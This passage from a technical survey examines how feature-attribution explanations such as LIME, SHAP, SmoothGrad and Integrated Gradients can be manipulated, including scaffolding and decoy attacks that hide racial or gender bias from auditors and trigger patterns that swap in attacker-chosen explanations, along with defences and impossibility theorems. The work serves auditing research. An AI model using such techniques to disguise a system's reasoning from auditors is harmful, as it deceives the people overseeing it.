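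With one decoy, LIME ranked the decoy first for every test record in COMPAS and the communities data, and for 91% in German Credit. SHAP ranked a feature other than race or gender first for 84% of records in COMPAS, 100% in the communities data and 85% in German Credit. With two decoys, SHAP's figures fell to 67% in COMPAS and 71% in the communities data. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's rule that the scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread credit over several features. When the altered models could not distinguish queries from real records, both methods ranked race first, which supports the explanation that off-data queries cause the misleading rankings.

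Slack and colleagues' models built to fool LIME agreed with the original discriminatory model on every test record. Their models built to fool SHAP agreed on 91% of records in COMPAS, 80% in German Credit and 75% in the communities data. The SHAP models therefore decided up to a quarter of real cases differently, so some of the change in SHAP's explanations may have accurately reflected a change in the model's decisions. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), which repeats the attack, describes the original and altered models as using the same discriminatory procedure and making similar predictions. This is true of Slack and colleagues' LIME models but only roughly true of their SHAP models.

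Heo and colleagues reported only accuracy, which can stay the same while individual predictions change. Accuracy is the weaker of Noppel and Wressnegger's two standards for an altered model. The other two studies compared individual predictions.

Noppel and Wressnegger classify the work by Heo and Anders as model manipulation. They put Slack and colleagues' attack under manipulation of the whole system, which also covers providers who show explanations from a stand-in model. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, Noppel (2026) adds manipulation of the training data as a fourth category and cites Slack and colleagues under both model and system manipulation. For an auditor, Slack and colleagues' attack is closer to model manipulation, because running LIME independently on the altered model would still give the false map.

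Researchers have proposed ways to detect such dishonest explanations from queries, but *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that these methods cannot eliminate fairwashing in general.

### Explanations that ignore everything off the data

If the freedom to change a map comes from directions off the data, an obvious defence is to remove those directions from the map. Anders and colleagues proposed the projected map

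P∇f(x)

where P keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the directions in which real data vary near x. Two models that agree on all real data have the same slopes in these directions, so their projected maps are identical.

For the loan model, the projection gave 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes both before and after the manipulation, so it revealed the discrimination that the manipulation had hidden. On images, the projected maps of the original and altered networks looked alike and contained less noise than ordinary gradients. When Anders and colleagues altered a network specifically to change its projected maps, they had much less success than with ordinary maps.

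The projection also discards every difference between models that agree on the data. In the two-feature example, real data vary only along the diagonal, so the maps (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1001, −1000) all become (½, ½). As with conditional SHAP, an auditor cannot tell the income model from the neighbourhood model. That is the right result if the two features always vary together, but it hides a risk if they can vary separately.

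An attacker may even control when the model receives inputs unlike the real data. Noppel describes altered models that give correct predictions and ordinary explanation maps until a particular pattern appears in the input. The pattern then triggers a prediction and an explanation that the attacker chose. If the pattern never occurs in real data, the auditor cannot infer the model's response to it from agreement on real data.

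The defence also requires an estimate of the directions along the data. For images of digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues estimated them from similar training images. The colour photographs were too sparse for this, so they trained another neural network to learn the directions, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe the task as computationally demanding and challenging for larger images such as those in ImageNet. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) proposes judging any attribution map by its alignment with the data, but finds that current models and methods achieve this alignment only imperfectly.

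Another way to ignore off-data behaviour is never to query it. In *Rule of Thumb* (August 2026), Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues present a method that uses only the outputs a system has already given on real records. It fits a simple model of the form

C(x) ≈ F(sum of fⱼ(xⱼ) over the features j in J, plus G), for every subset J of the features

Here C(x) is the system's output, fⱼ(xⱼ) is the score of feature j, and G sets the prediction when no feature is known. For classifiers, F is the sigmoid. Because the approximation has to work for every subset of features, a feature's score measures how much a guess about the output should change when the feature's value becomes known.

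Rawal and colleagues repeated Slack and colleagues' attack on the same three datasets. In each setting, they used one altered model to attack LIME and another to attack SHAP. The table gives the percentage of records for which each method correctly ranked race or gender first.

| Dataset and number of decoys | LIME | Rule of Thumb, same model | SHAP | Rule of Thumb, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
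| German Credit, 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| COMPAS, 1 | 0 | 100 | 1.9 | 100 |
| COMPAS, 2 | 0.3 | 100 | 35.0 | 100 |
| Communities, 1 | 0 | 89.5 | 4.0 | 90.5 |
| Communities, 2 | 0 | 91.0 | 1.0 | 90.0 |

LIME and SHAP almost always failed. The one partial exception was SHAP on COMPAS with two decoys, and this result closely matches the original experiment, in which race still ranked first for 33% of records. On the communities data with two decoys, SHAP did much worse than in the original experiment, in which race still ranked first for 29%.

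Rawal and colleagues claim that their method is immune to this attack. Their reasoning is sound, because a model's behaviour on artificial inputs cannot affect a method that doesn't use them. But their test was easy. Race or gender determined most of the predictions on real inputs, so comparing the predictions for each group would have exposed the discrimination without a map. A harder test would use a model with a hidden bias that affects only a few people.

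The method also shares the projection's limitation that two models with the same outputs on real records must get the same map. In the two-feature example, suppose each feature averages zero and is present in half of the subsets. The best squared-error fit gives both f and g the map (⅔, ⅔) at the input (1, 1), so each model gets a high score for a feature it doesn't use. A high score shows that a feature helps predict the system's decisions, which can be evidence of unequal outcomes, but it does not show that the system relies on the feature.

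Rawal and colleagues also show that someone can change an audit's result without altering any model. The news outlet The Markup had audited Amazon's product rankings by training a stand-in model on listings from the website and explaining the stand-in. Rawal and colleagues trained alternatives with similar accuracy. In The Markup's model, whether a product was an Amazon brand accounted for 85% of total feature importance, by a standard measure for tree-based models. In one alternative it accounted for only 26%, though both models were 69% accurate. A critic of the audit could therefore pick whichever stand-in gave the explanation they preferred. Some of the difference between the explanations may reflect real differences in the models' predictions, since two models that are each wrong 31% of the time can be wrong about different products.

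### Why input stability does not help

In the two-feature example, the gradient of f(x) + λ(x₁ − x₂) is (1 + λ, −λ) at every input, so the gradient map is perfectly stable and its max-sensitivity is zero for every λ. The altered loan model's gradient map is just as stable, because the model's weights are 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000 for every applicant.

A manipulated map that always highlights the frame can be more stable than an unmanipulated one, which has to change when the object in the picture moves. An auditor who took stability as a sign that a map had not been manipulated could therefore prefer the altered network.

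Making a network's predictions robust to small changes in the input does not prevent the manipulation either. Heo and colleagues made a ResNet50 robust in this way through adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs designed to fool it. They could still make its Grad-CAM maps highlight the frame while it kept its accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images. SmoothGrad maps were harder to manipulate. Producing convincing false ones for VGG19 reduced its top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five best guesses, by around 10%. They attribute this difficulty to SmoothGrad's use of gradients at many points.

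Noppel and Wressnegger's definitions of robustness compare the maps of a single model at two inputs, so even the strictest sets no limit on how far a developer can change the maps before the audit begins. A certificate against this manipulation would have to cover changes to the model's parameters.

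## What smoothing gains and what it erases

Averaging over noise may help defend explanations against manipulation. SmoothGrad's maps changed less than most when attackers altered the input, and Heo and colleagues found them harder to falsify by altering the model. But averaging also removes whatever varies quickly from one input to the next, which can include the difference between two models.

Typical settings, such as those in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), use noise with a standard deviation of 5% to 20% of the input's range and average about 50 maps. Newer methods still rely on averaging. *DAVE* (2026), for instance, averages over small random changes to the input to suppress the unstable parts of maps for vision transformers.

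Smoothing also helps against attackers who know about it. Dombrowski and colleagues compared plain explanation maps with SmoothGrad maps and with maps from a copy of the network whose activation functions they had smoothed. Both kinds of smoothed map were substantially harder to manipulate, even when the attack targeted them directly.

### Steadier and more faithful at once

Because even a constant map is perfectly stable, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measured two things. One was max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map within a set distance of the input. The other was infidelity, which measures how badly the map predicts the effect of changing the input. Let I be a random change that the tester subtracts from the input. Multiplying each feature's score by its change and adding up the results gives a predicted change in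 the output. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

average over I of [I·E(f, x) − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

For the model 3x₁ + x₂, the map (3, 1) predicts every change exactly, so its infidelity is zero. The constant map (0.5, 0.5) predicts that lowering x₁ by 1 will lower the output by 0.5. The output falls by 3 instead, so the squared error is 6.25.

The best map depends on which changes to the input the tester chooses. The plain gradient minimises infidelity when the tester makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, but other maps do better when the changes are larger, such as removing a whole patch of an image.

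Yeh and colleagues proved a limit on each measure after smoothing:

max-sensitivity of the smoothed map at x ≤ average max-sensitivity of the original map near x

infidelity of the smoothed map at x ≤ [C₂ ÷ (1 − 2√C₁)] × average infidelity of the original map near x

C₁ is small when the effect of a change I on the output varies little between neighbouring inputs, relative to the errors in the maps' predictions. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small when the errors of neighbouring maps cancel. If half of those maps predict 1 too high and the other half 1 too low, their average is exactly right and C₂ is zero. The smoothed map is certain to have lower infidelity than the neighbourhood's average if C₂ is below 1 − 2√C₁. With C₁ = 0.04, for example, C₂ has to be below 0.6. If C₁ is ¼ or more, the theorem gives no useful limit.

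In the experiments, smoothing never made either measure worse. The table gives the results for the gradient multiplied by the input, with infidelity measured by removing square patches.

| Images | Max-sensitivity, plain | Max-sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, plain | Infidelity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
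| ImageNet | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

On ImageNet, smoothing halved the instability but barely changed the infidelity. The lowest infidelity, 0.04, came from a map that Yeh and colleagues designed to minimise it, but that map's max-sensitivity was 1.33, worse than the plain gradient's. So smoothing a poor map can improve both measures, but the most faithful map was not the most stable. Infidelity fell at first as they increased the smoothing, then rose when they smoothed too much.

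### Faithful to large changes or to small ones

*Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (Tan and Tian, 2023) reached a less favourable conclusion about smoothing. It proved that a model's robustness determines that of its explanations, so a robust model gives robust explanations without any loss of faithfulness. Smoothing a non-robust model makes its explanations strictly more robust but can make them less faithful. Tan and Tian proved this trade-off for SmoothGrad and supported the theory with tests of six explanation methods on four network architectures. Subhash and colleagues call the trade-off inevitable, but Tan and Tian claim only that an explanation "may" become less faithful.

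Tan and Tian disagree with Yeh and colleagues largely because the two groups define faithfulness differently. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) points out that Tan and Tian's measure can amount to how closely a map matches the gradient. The plain gradient is perfect by that standard, so any smoothing that changes the map must make it worse. Yeh and colleagues' measure can reward smoothing because it allows much larger changes to the input.

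The function f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(20x) is a straight line with a small ripple. Its gradient at x = 0 is 3, but heavy smoothing reduces it to about 1.

| Input lowered by | Actual fall in output | Fall predicted by the gradient | Fall predicted by the smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The smoothed gradient closely approximates the effect of a large change in income, so an auditor who wants to know what would happen if an applicant earned much more should prefer it. The unsmoothed gradient is accurate for small changes and keeps the detail an auditor needs when they suspect a special rule for a narrow range of incomes. Tadesse and colleagues cite evidence that people audit models for compliance better with more faithful explanations, but answer what-if questions better with more robust ones.

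Whether a robust model automatically gives steady maps also depends on what "robust" means. Adding 0.001·sin(1000x) to a model never changes its output by more than 0.001, but it changes the gradient by up to 1 in either direction. A model can therefore have very steady outputs and an unsteady gradient. LIME compares outputs at widely spaced inputs, so it would give almost the same map with or without the added term.

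More smoothing does not even guarantee more stability. Tadesse and colleagues measured robustness by the average difference between the maps of different inputs, and tested SmoothGrad on simple functions where its effect is easy to calculate:

- For x³, the gradient is 3x² and the smoothed gradient is 3x² + 3σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Every score rises by the same amount, so the map moves away from the gradient without becoming any steadier.
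- For eˣ, smoothing multiplies every score by exp(σ²/2). With σ = 1, all the differences between maps grow by 65%, so faithfulness to the gradient and robustness both get worse.

Yeh and colleagues' theorem allows this because it compares the smoothed map at x with the average instability near x, which can be higher than the instability at x itself.

### Smoothing and retrained networks

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, analysed how smoothing affects the way a model's maps vary with its training data. Their stability error measures how much replacing one training example can affect the distance between a network's map and the average map over all possible training sets. Their fidelity error is the distance between a network's smoothed and unsmoothed maps. They proved that for SmoothGrad

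stability error ≤ A × σ^(−1/(1 + βc))

fidelity error ≤ B × σ × √m

Here m is the number of input features, c sets the size of the training steps, β limits how sharply the slope of the training loss can change, and A and B do not depend on σ. If βc = 1, doubling the noise level divides the first limit by 1.41 and doubles the second.

The first limit falls because smoothing ties a map to the model's outputs. For Gaussian noise ε, a standard identity gives

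smoothed gradient at x = average over ε of f(x + ε) × ε ÷ σ²

Because the right-hand side contains no gradients, if the outputs of two models differ by at most η at every input, their smoothed maps can differ by at most about 0.8η/σ, even though their plain gradients can differ by any amount. Randomised smoothing, a way of proving limits on how far an output can change, also averages over noise.

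This restricts a dishonest developer, but it also limits what an auditor can find, because two models with nearly identical outputs everywhere must have similar smoothed maps, however differently they compute those outputs. The restriction applies only if the outputs also agree on the noisy inputs, most of which fall outside the data distribution. The altered loan model with the added tax feature agrees with the original only on real applicants, so the restriction does not apply to it. Because the altered model is linear, smoothing leaves its misleading map unchanged.

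Ye and Farnia's two limits do not by themselves prove a trade-off, because an upper limit on an error can rise without the error rising. For example, smoothing changes nothing in a multi-layer network with only linear units, so the fidelity error is zero at every noise level even though its limit grows with σ. Similarly, at very low noise, SmoothGrad's stability limit is looser than the plain gradient's, although the two maps are almost identical.

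Ye and Farnia's experiments are better evidence. They trained pairs of networks on separate halves of CIFAR-10 and on two separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images. As they raised the noise level, the two networks' maps moved closer together and each map moved further from its unsmoothed version. However, the distance between two maps also falls if smoothing just shrinks all the scores. Similarity measures that depend less on the maps' overall size are more informative, and these were highest at an intermediate noise level.

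The table gives these scores for plain and smoothed gradients, with noise at 15% of the input's range. Overlap is the number of pixels that score in the top 500 on both maps, divided by the number that do so on at least one. Swin-T is a transformer and ConvNeXt-T is a recent convolutional network.

| Pair of networks | Structural similarity, plain | Structural similarity, smoothed | Overlap, plain | Overlap, smoothed |
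|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet50s, different training pictures | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Two ResNet50s, different training recipes | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-T | 0.102 | 0.167 | 0.035 | 0.079 |

Ye and Farnia present the higher scores in every row as a gain in stability. For an auditor, the higher scores in the last two rows could be a drawback, because smoothing also made the maps of quite different networks more alike.

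The ratio of between-model to within-model distance is a better guide. The distance here is one minus the structural similarity. For ResNet50 and Swin-T, smoothing raised the ratio from 1.08 to 1.11 if the auditor considers a change of training pictures harmless, and lowered it from 1.06 to 1.05 if the auditor considers a change of training recipe harmless. Smoothing therefore hardly affected the ability to tell these networks apart. The comparison is rough, because nobody matched the networks' predictions and a different architecture need not mean different reasoning.

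Ye and Farnia recommend different amounts of smoothing for different purposes. A scientist who uses a network to learn about anaemia wants a map that would survive retraining on other patients. Someone debugging a particular network wants to see that network's peculiarities. An auditor usually needs to see them too, since the peculiarities of the deployed model are what affect people.

### Which details a noise level removes

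A function can be written as a sum of waves, some slow and some fast. A wave of frequency k completes one cycle every 2π/k units of input. Taking the gradient multiplies the wave's height by k, so fast waves dominate the plain gradient even when they hardly affect the output. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies the height by exp(−k²σ²/2), which is close to zero for fast waves. The two effects together give

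k × exp(−k²σ²/2)

This factor is largest at k = 1/σ, so a smoothed map emphasises waves near a frequency set by the noise level. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) proves that SmoothGrad maps built from squared gradients can contradict each other at different noise levels.

Smoothing can change which feature ranks first in a gradient map. The function sin(x₁) + 0.1·sin(20x₂) has the gradient (1, 2) at the origin, so the second feature ranks first. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 gives (1.00, 0.27), so the first feature ranks first. Both maps are correct calculations for the same model and input, so a provider who can choose the noise level can choose the ranking. An auditor should fix the noise level before seeing any maps.

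It is tempting to assume that the fine detail in a gradient map is just noise. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* treats this as an open question. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the detail reflects sharp changes in the function that the network has learned. Removing it then means explaining a smoother stand-in, f̃, and they define the cost as the explanation gap:

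G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

They warn that the mismatch can be large enough to produce the same explanation for models that behave differently.

For many explanation methods, nobody can write down the stand-in, so Mehrpanah and colleagues estimated the gap from expected frequency, which measures how much fine detail a map contains. SmoothGrad lowered expected frequency by 27% for a simple convolutional network, 6% for ResNet50 and less than 1% for a vision transformer. The reduction was only 3% for a similar convolutional network trained with smoother units, because the plain gradient already contained little fine detail. Grad-CAM lowered expected frequency by 49% for ResNet50.

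This estimate has a serious limitation for audits because it compares how much fine detail two maps contain and ignores where that detail is. If the highlight moved from a tumour to healthy tissue without changing shape, the estimated gap would be zero, although Mehrpanah and colleagues count this indifference to location as an advantage. A small value therefore does not establish that a smoothed map highlights the right place.

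### When smoothing hides the difference between two models

A simple illustration shows how smoothing can improve stability without helping an auditor. Suppose the auditor wants to distinguish

f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + a·sin(kx)

1. The gradients are 1 and 1 + ak·cos(kx), so the gap between the two maps is ak·cos(kx).
2. Adding noise ε changes the gap to ak·cos(kx + kε), which equals ak·[cos(kx)cos(kε) − sin(kx)sin(kε)].
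3. For Gaussian noise, sin(kε) averages to zero and cos(kε) averages to exp(−k²σ²/2). The smoothed gap is therefore ak·cos(kx) × exp(−k²σ²/2).

All the variation in f₂'s map comes from the same cosine, so smoothing reduces its instability by the same factor. The values below are for a = 0.1 and k = 20.

| kσ | Factor | Largest gap between the models' maps | Largest change in f₂'s map between two inputs | Gap ÷ change |
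|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 2.43 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

At kσ = 3, f₂'s map is about 90 times as stable as before, but the gap has shrunk by the same factor. In practice the auditor is worse off, because the average also contains sampling error. At x = 0, the average of 50 noisy gradients of f₂ typically misses the true value by about 0.2, which is nine times the gap. Cutting that error to half the gap would take about 16,000 noisy copies of the input.

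The result changes if the unwanted variation has a different frequency from the difference the auditor is looking for. Suppose each retraining adds a random ripple of frequency m to the model. Smoothing multiplies the ratio of the difference sought to the unwanted variation by

exp((m² − k²)σ²/2)

If the difference has frequency 10, the ripple has frequency 20 and σ = 0.1, smoothing multiplies the ratio of difference to ripple by 4.5. If the frequencies are swapped, the ratio falls to 22% of its original value. Smoothing therefore helps when the ripple is faster than the difference and does harm when it is slower.

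The income and neighbourhood models are an easy case for smoothing because their gradients, (2, 0) and (0, 2), differ by the same amount at every input. An auditor can smooth away the variation from retraining without losing any of that difference.

A lender could make the difference much harder to find by using neighbourhood only within a narrow band of incomes. Let income x₁ run from 0 to 1, let x₂ be a score for the neighbourhood, and let the model be

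f(x) = x₁ + exp(−(x₁ − 0.5)² ÷ (2 × 0.01²)) × x₂

For an applicant with an income of 0.5, the gradient is (1, 1), so neighbourhood matters as much as income. With noise of σ = 0.15, the smoothed map is (1, 0.07), because most of the noisy copies have incomes outside the band. This is close to (1, 0), the map for a model that ignores neighbourhood. Less noise would reveal the rule, but would also leave more of the fast variation that attackers exploit.

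Large differences between models can survive smoothing. Yeh and colleagues randomised the last layer of a ResNet50 and compared its maps with those of the original network. Smoothing reduced the average rank correlation between the two sets of gradient maps from 0.17 to 0.10, making them easier to tell apart. For maps of absolute values, smoothing raised the correlation slightly, from 0.57 to 0.62. But a network with a randomised last layer makes useless predictions, so an auditor could detect it without a map.

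Yeh and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to a real audit. They made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one model that relied on the animal and another that relied on the caption, both with accuracy above 95%. Sixteen people then saw pictures whose captions matched the animal, along with the model's prediction and a map, and had to work out which half the model used. Each person judged both models with each kind of map, which gave 32 answers per method.

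| Map | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Map designed to minimise infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

In Yeh and colleagues' study, smoothing reduced the gradient's infidelity by almost a third, but people who saw the smoothed maps did no better than chance. The map that helped people answer correctly was made by removing one half of the picture at a time and recording how the output changed. This method directly tested the two possible answers, which the researchers knew in advance because they had built the models. An auditor looking for an unknown bias would first have to guess which features to remove.

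## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Every method tested so far has failed somewhere, but a better one might succeed. A theorem can show whether that is possible for a whole class of methods, though its scope depends on its premises.

### When good advice has to jump

An explanation provides recourse if it tells someone, such as a rejected loan applicant, what to change. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) treats an attribution map as a direction in which to change the features, where a positive score means "raise this feature" and a negative score means "lower it".

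In their definition, an applicant with features x can move at most a distance δ and needs the move to bring a gain of at least τ. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever some reachable input y would bring that gain, the map points towards such an input:

E(f, x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0

The map's length does not matter, and if several directions would help, the map may point in any of them. The second requirement is continuity, meaning the map does not jump as x changes gradually. Continuity is usually a weaker requirement than input stability, because a continuous map can still change very fast.

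Suppose applicants want to raise the output of the model f(x) = x² by at least 1 and can move x by up to 2. Then no map meets both requirements.

1. Moving right by 2 raises the output by (x + 2)² − x² = 4x + 4, which is enough if x is at least −0.75.
2. Moving left by 2 raises it by 4 − 4x, which is enough if x is at most 0.75. In both directions, if the full move is not enough, no shorter move is either.
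3. At x = −1, only a move to the left helps, so the map has to be negative. At x = 1, only a move to the right helps, so it has to be positive.
4. A continuous map that is negative at −1 and positive at 1 has to equal zero somewhere in between. A map of zero gives no direction, yet every applicant on the line has a move that would help.

SmoothGrad is continuous but does not always provide recourse. Its map is 2x, so it gives no direction at x = 0, even though a move of 2 either way would raise the output by 4. An explanation that points to the nearest satisfactory value provides recourse for every applicant but is not continuous. It directs an applicant just below zero to move about 1 to the left and an applicant just above zero to move about 1 to the right. An attacker could therefore reverse the advice with an invisible change to the input, although the advice is correct both before and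 after the change.

The general theorem covers any measure of gain that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the move. It assumes that some change of output would satisfy a currently dissatisfied applicant, and that there is room to move further than δ in a straight line. Under these assumptions, Fokkema and colleagues construct a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. Their model is flat in the middle and reaches the desired output on either side, so the argument for x² applies to it.

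A method can also fail for many inputs at once. For the model e^(−x²) with reference 0, completeness forces the Integrated Gradients score to be e^(−x²) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0. The score, read as a direction, therefore points left for almost every applicant, but an applicant far to the right can lower the output only by moving further right.

Fokkema and colleagues also tested a checker that accepts a profile picture if the person stands out enough from the background. It measures contrast as the squared difference in average brightness between the two. For one rejected picture, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored every pixel zero, although a darker background would have made the picture acceptable.

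They consider several ways out:

- **Simpler models.** If the inputs with an acceptable output form a convex region, one with no dents or gaps, each input has a single nearest acceptable point, and the direction to it changes continuously. Linear classifiers qualify, but few models used in practice do.
- **More abstract features.** If the explanation described pictures by their contrast, the advice would always be to increase it. The user would still have to work out how.
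- **Rare exceptions.** The inputs where the advice jumps may be rare, but many people can be close enough to one to get very different advice from their neighbours.
- **Sets of directions.** An explanation could list every direction that helps. For x², the list would be "left" below −0.75, "left or right" from −0.75 to 0.75, and "right" above 0.75. The list still changes abruptly at two points, but close neighbours always share at least one option.

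Auditors often need less information from an explanation than applicants do. To find out whether a feature matters, an auditor does not need to know which direction to change it, and could use the largest change in output that a move of at most δ can cause. For x² with δ = 2, this is 4|x| + 4, which is never zero. This measure is continuous whenever the model is, so the theorem does not prevent a continuous map from showing that a feature matters. The conflict returns if the auditor wants to check whether a lender's advice to rejected applicants would work. The theorem also concerns one model at different inputs, so it does not limit how well a map can distinguish two models.

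### Scores that fit any behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a map reveals about a model's behaviour near an input, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score. Their theorems cover methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if its scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over a chosen set of reference inputs.
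- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, a feature's score is what the method would give that feature's function on its own.

Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for conditional SHAP but did not prove them. For a model that is a sum of one-feature functions fⱼ, the two properties together determine every score:

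φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the reference inputs

The score compares the function's value at x with its average value elsewhere, so it need not reflect how the function behaves around x. It is therefore easy to construct a misleading model by choosing any behaviour within δ of the applicant, attaching a straight line outside that range, and tilting the line until the average over the reference inputs produces the desired score.

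For example, if the applicant's income is at x = 0 and can change by up to 1, and the single reference input is at −2, the score is f(0) − f(−2). Each model below is linear from x = −2 to x = −1.

| Model | Output between −1 and 1 | Output at the reference | Score | Effect of a higher income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | 0 | 0 | Raises the output |
| B | −x | 0 | 0 | Lowers the output |
| C | x | −5 | 5 | Raises the output |
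| D | −x | −5 | 5 | Lowers the output |
| E | 0 | −5 | 5 | None |

A score of 5 is compatible with all three effects, and a score of 0 does not mean that income is irrelevant.

Suppose an auditor sees only the map for this applicant and has to decide whether the output rises or falls with income. Let p be the auditor's lowest chance of being right over all the models that rise, and q the lowest chance over all those that fall. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

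p + q ≤ 1

The proof uses pairs like A and B, which have the same map. If the auditor answers "rises" with probability h on seeing that map, then p is at most h and q is at most 1 − h, so p + q is at most 1. Someone who ignored the map and flipped a coin would also reach 1.

The theorem's two main premises are that the class of models includes the straight-line extensions, which ordinary neural networks can represent, and that some reference inputs lie outside the range the auditor is asking about. With the reference at −0.5, model A would score 0.5 and model B −0.5, so the auditor could tell them apart.

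The theorem also assumes that the auditor sees the map for only one input. A second map could distinguish models A and B, because when the applicant's income rises from 0 to 0.5, the score rises by 0.5 for A and falls by 0.5 for B. But completeness makes these changes equal to the changes in each model's output, so the auditor could have distinguished the models from their outputs alone.

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. At x = 0 its scores for the five models are 1, −1, 1, −1 and 0, all correct. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes to a feature, while complete and linear methods can fail however small the changes are. How small the changes must be for the gradient to be reliable depends on the model, because a function can be flat at x and rise steeply just beyond it.

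Newer methods can also fall outside the theorem. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) proves that its method for language models is neither complete nor linear. Only comparisons between scores matter in that method, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. The theorem therefore does not rule out that the scores are reliable, but they could still be unreliable.

Because p and q are worst cases, the misleading models might be rare in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this for models of the form a·xⁿ − x. For example, x² − x has a slope of 1 at x = 1, so raising x raises the output. But if the reference inputs average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the score is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. When a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the score has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time.

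They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether the maps showed which direction of change raised the output and whether the feature had an unusually large effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images, where each feature was a single pixel. The tests only compared each score, or its magnitude, with a threshold, so another way of reading the maps might have worked better on these networks.

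The theorem is about what attribution maps fail to reveal when a method satisfies both completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do. Later papers have misreported it. *The Attribution Impossibility* describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

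### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model. To find out whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis, an auditor can change the watermark's pixels at random many times and see whether the output moves. This works if the auditor knows a limit on how fast the output can change, because any large effect must then span a range wide enough for random queries to find. The same limit does not make complete and linear methods reliable. The number of random queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues' example with ten pixels takes about 20,000.

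An auditor who queries a model directly learns only about the behavior they thought to test. The queries also have to resemble real cases, because a model like those built by Slack and colleagues can behave harmlessly on artificial records.

### Two networks, one function

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, requires attribution methods to satisfy the axiom of implementation invariance. If two networks give the same output for every input, a method must produce the same attributions for both.

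They give an example of two networks that differ only in this way. Let relu(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

f(x) = relu(relu(x₁) − 1 − relu(x₂))

g(x) = relu(relu(x₁ − 1) − relu(x₂))

If x₁ is at least 1, subtracting 1 before or after the inner relu makes no difference. If x₁ is below 1, the value inside the outer relu is never positive, so both networks output 0. They therefore compute the same function, and both output 1 at the input (3, 1).

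Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the reference (0, 0) to (3, 1). The output stays at 0 for the first half of the line, and the gradient is (1, −1) for the second half. The scores are therefore 3 × ½ = 1.5 and 1 × (−1) × ½ = −0.5. Both networks get the same scores because the calculation uses only the function's gradients.

DeepLIFT passes contributions backwards through the network and gives the two networks different maps. In f, the value entering the outer relu rises from −1 at the reference to 1, but the relu's output rises only from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT therefore passes back half of each contribution, and the map is (1.5, −0.5). In g, the value entering the outer relu and the relu's output both rise from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT passes each contribution back in full, and the map is (2, −1).

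Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a map should not depend on such details, because training could produce either network by chance. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) also warns that, without the axiom, scores may reflect unimportant features of a network's structure rather than how it makes decisions.

The axiom also protects against manipulation. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) starts with a network in which some regions of the image cannot affect the output. It then adds neurons whose effects cancel in the next layer, so every output stays the same. One version of LRP now assigns nearly all the importance to the regions that have no effect. A developer could mislead an auditor this way, and no test of the model's outputs would detect it. The trick cannot work against Integrated Gradients, which gives the same explanation for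 any exact rewrite of the same function and so has perfect model stability if those rewrites are the only changes counted as harmless.

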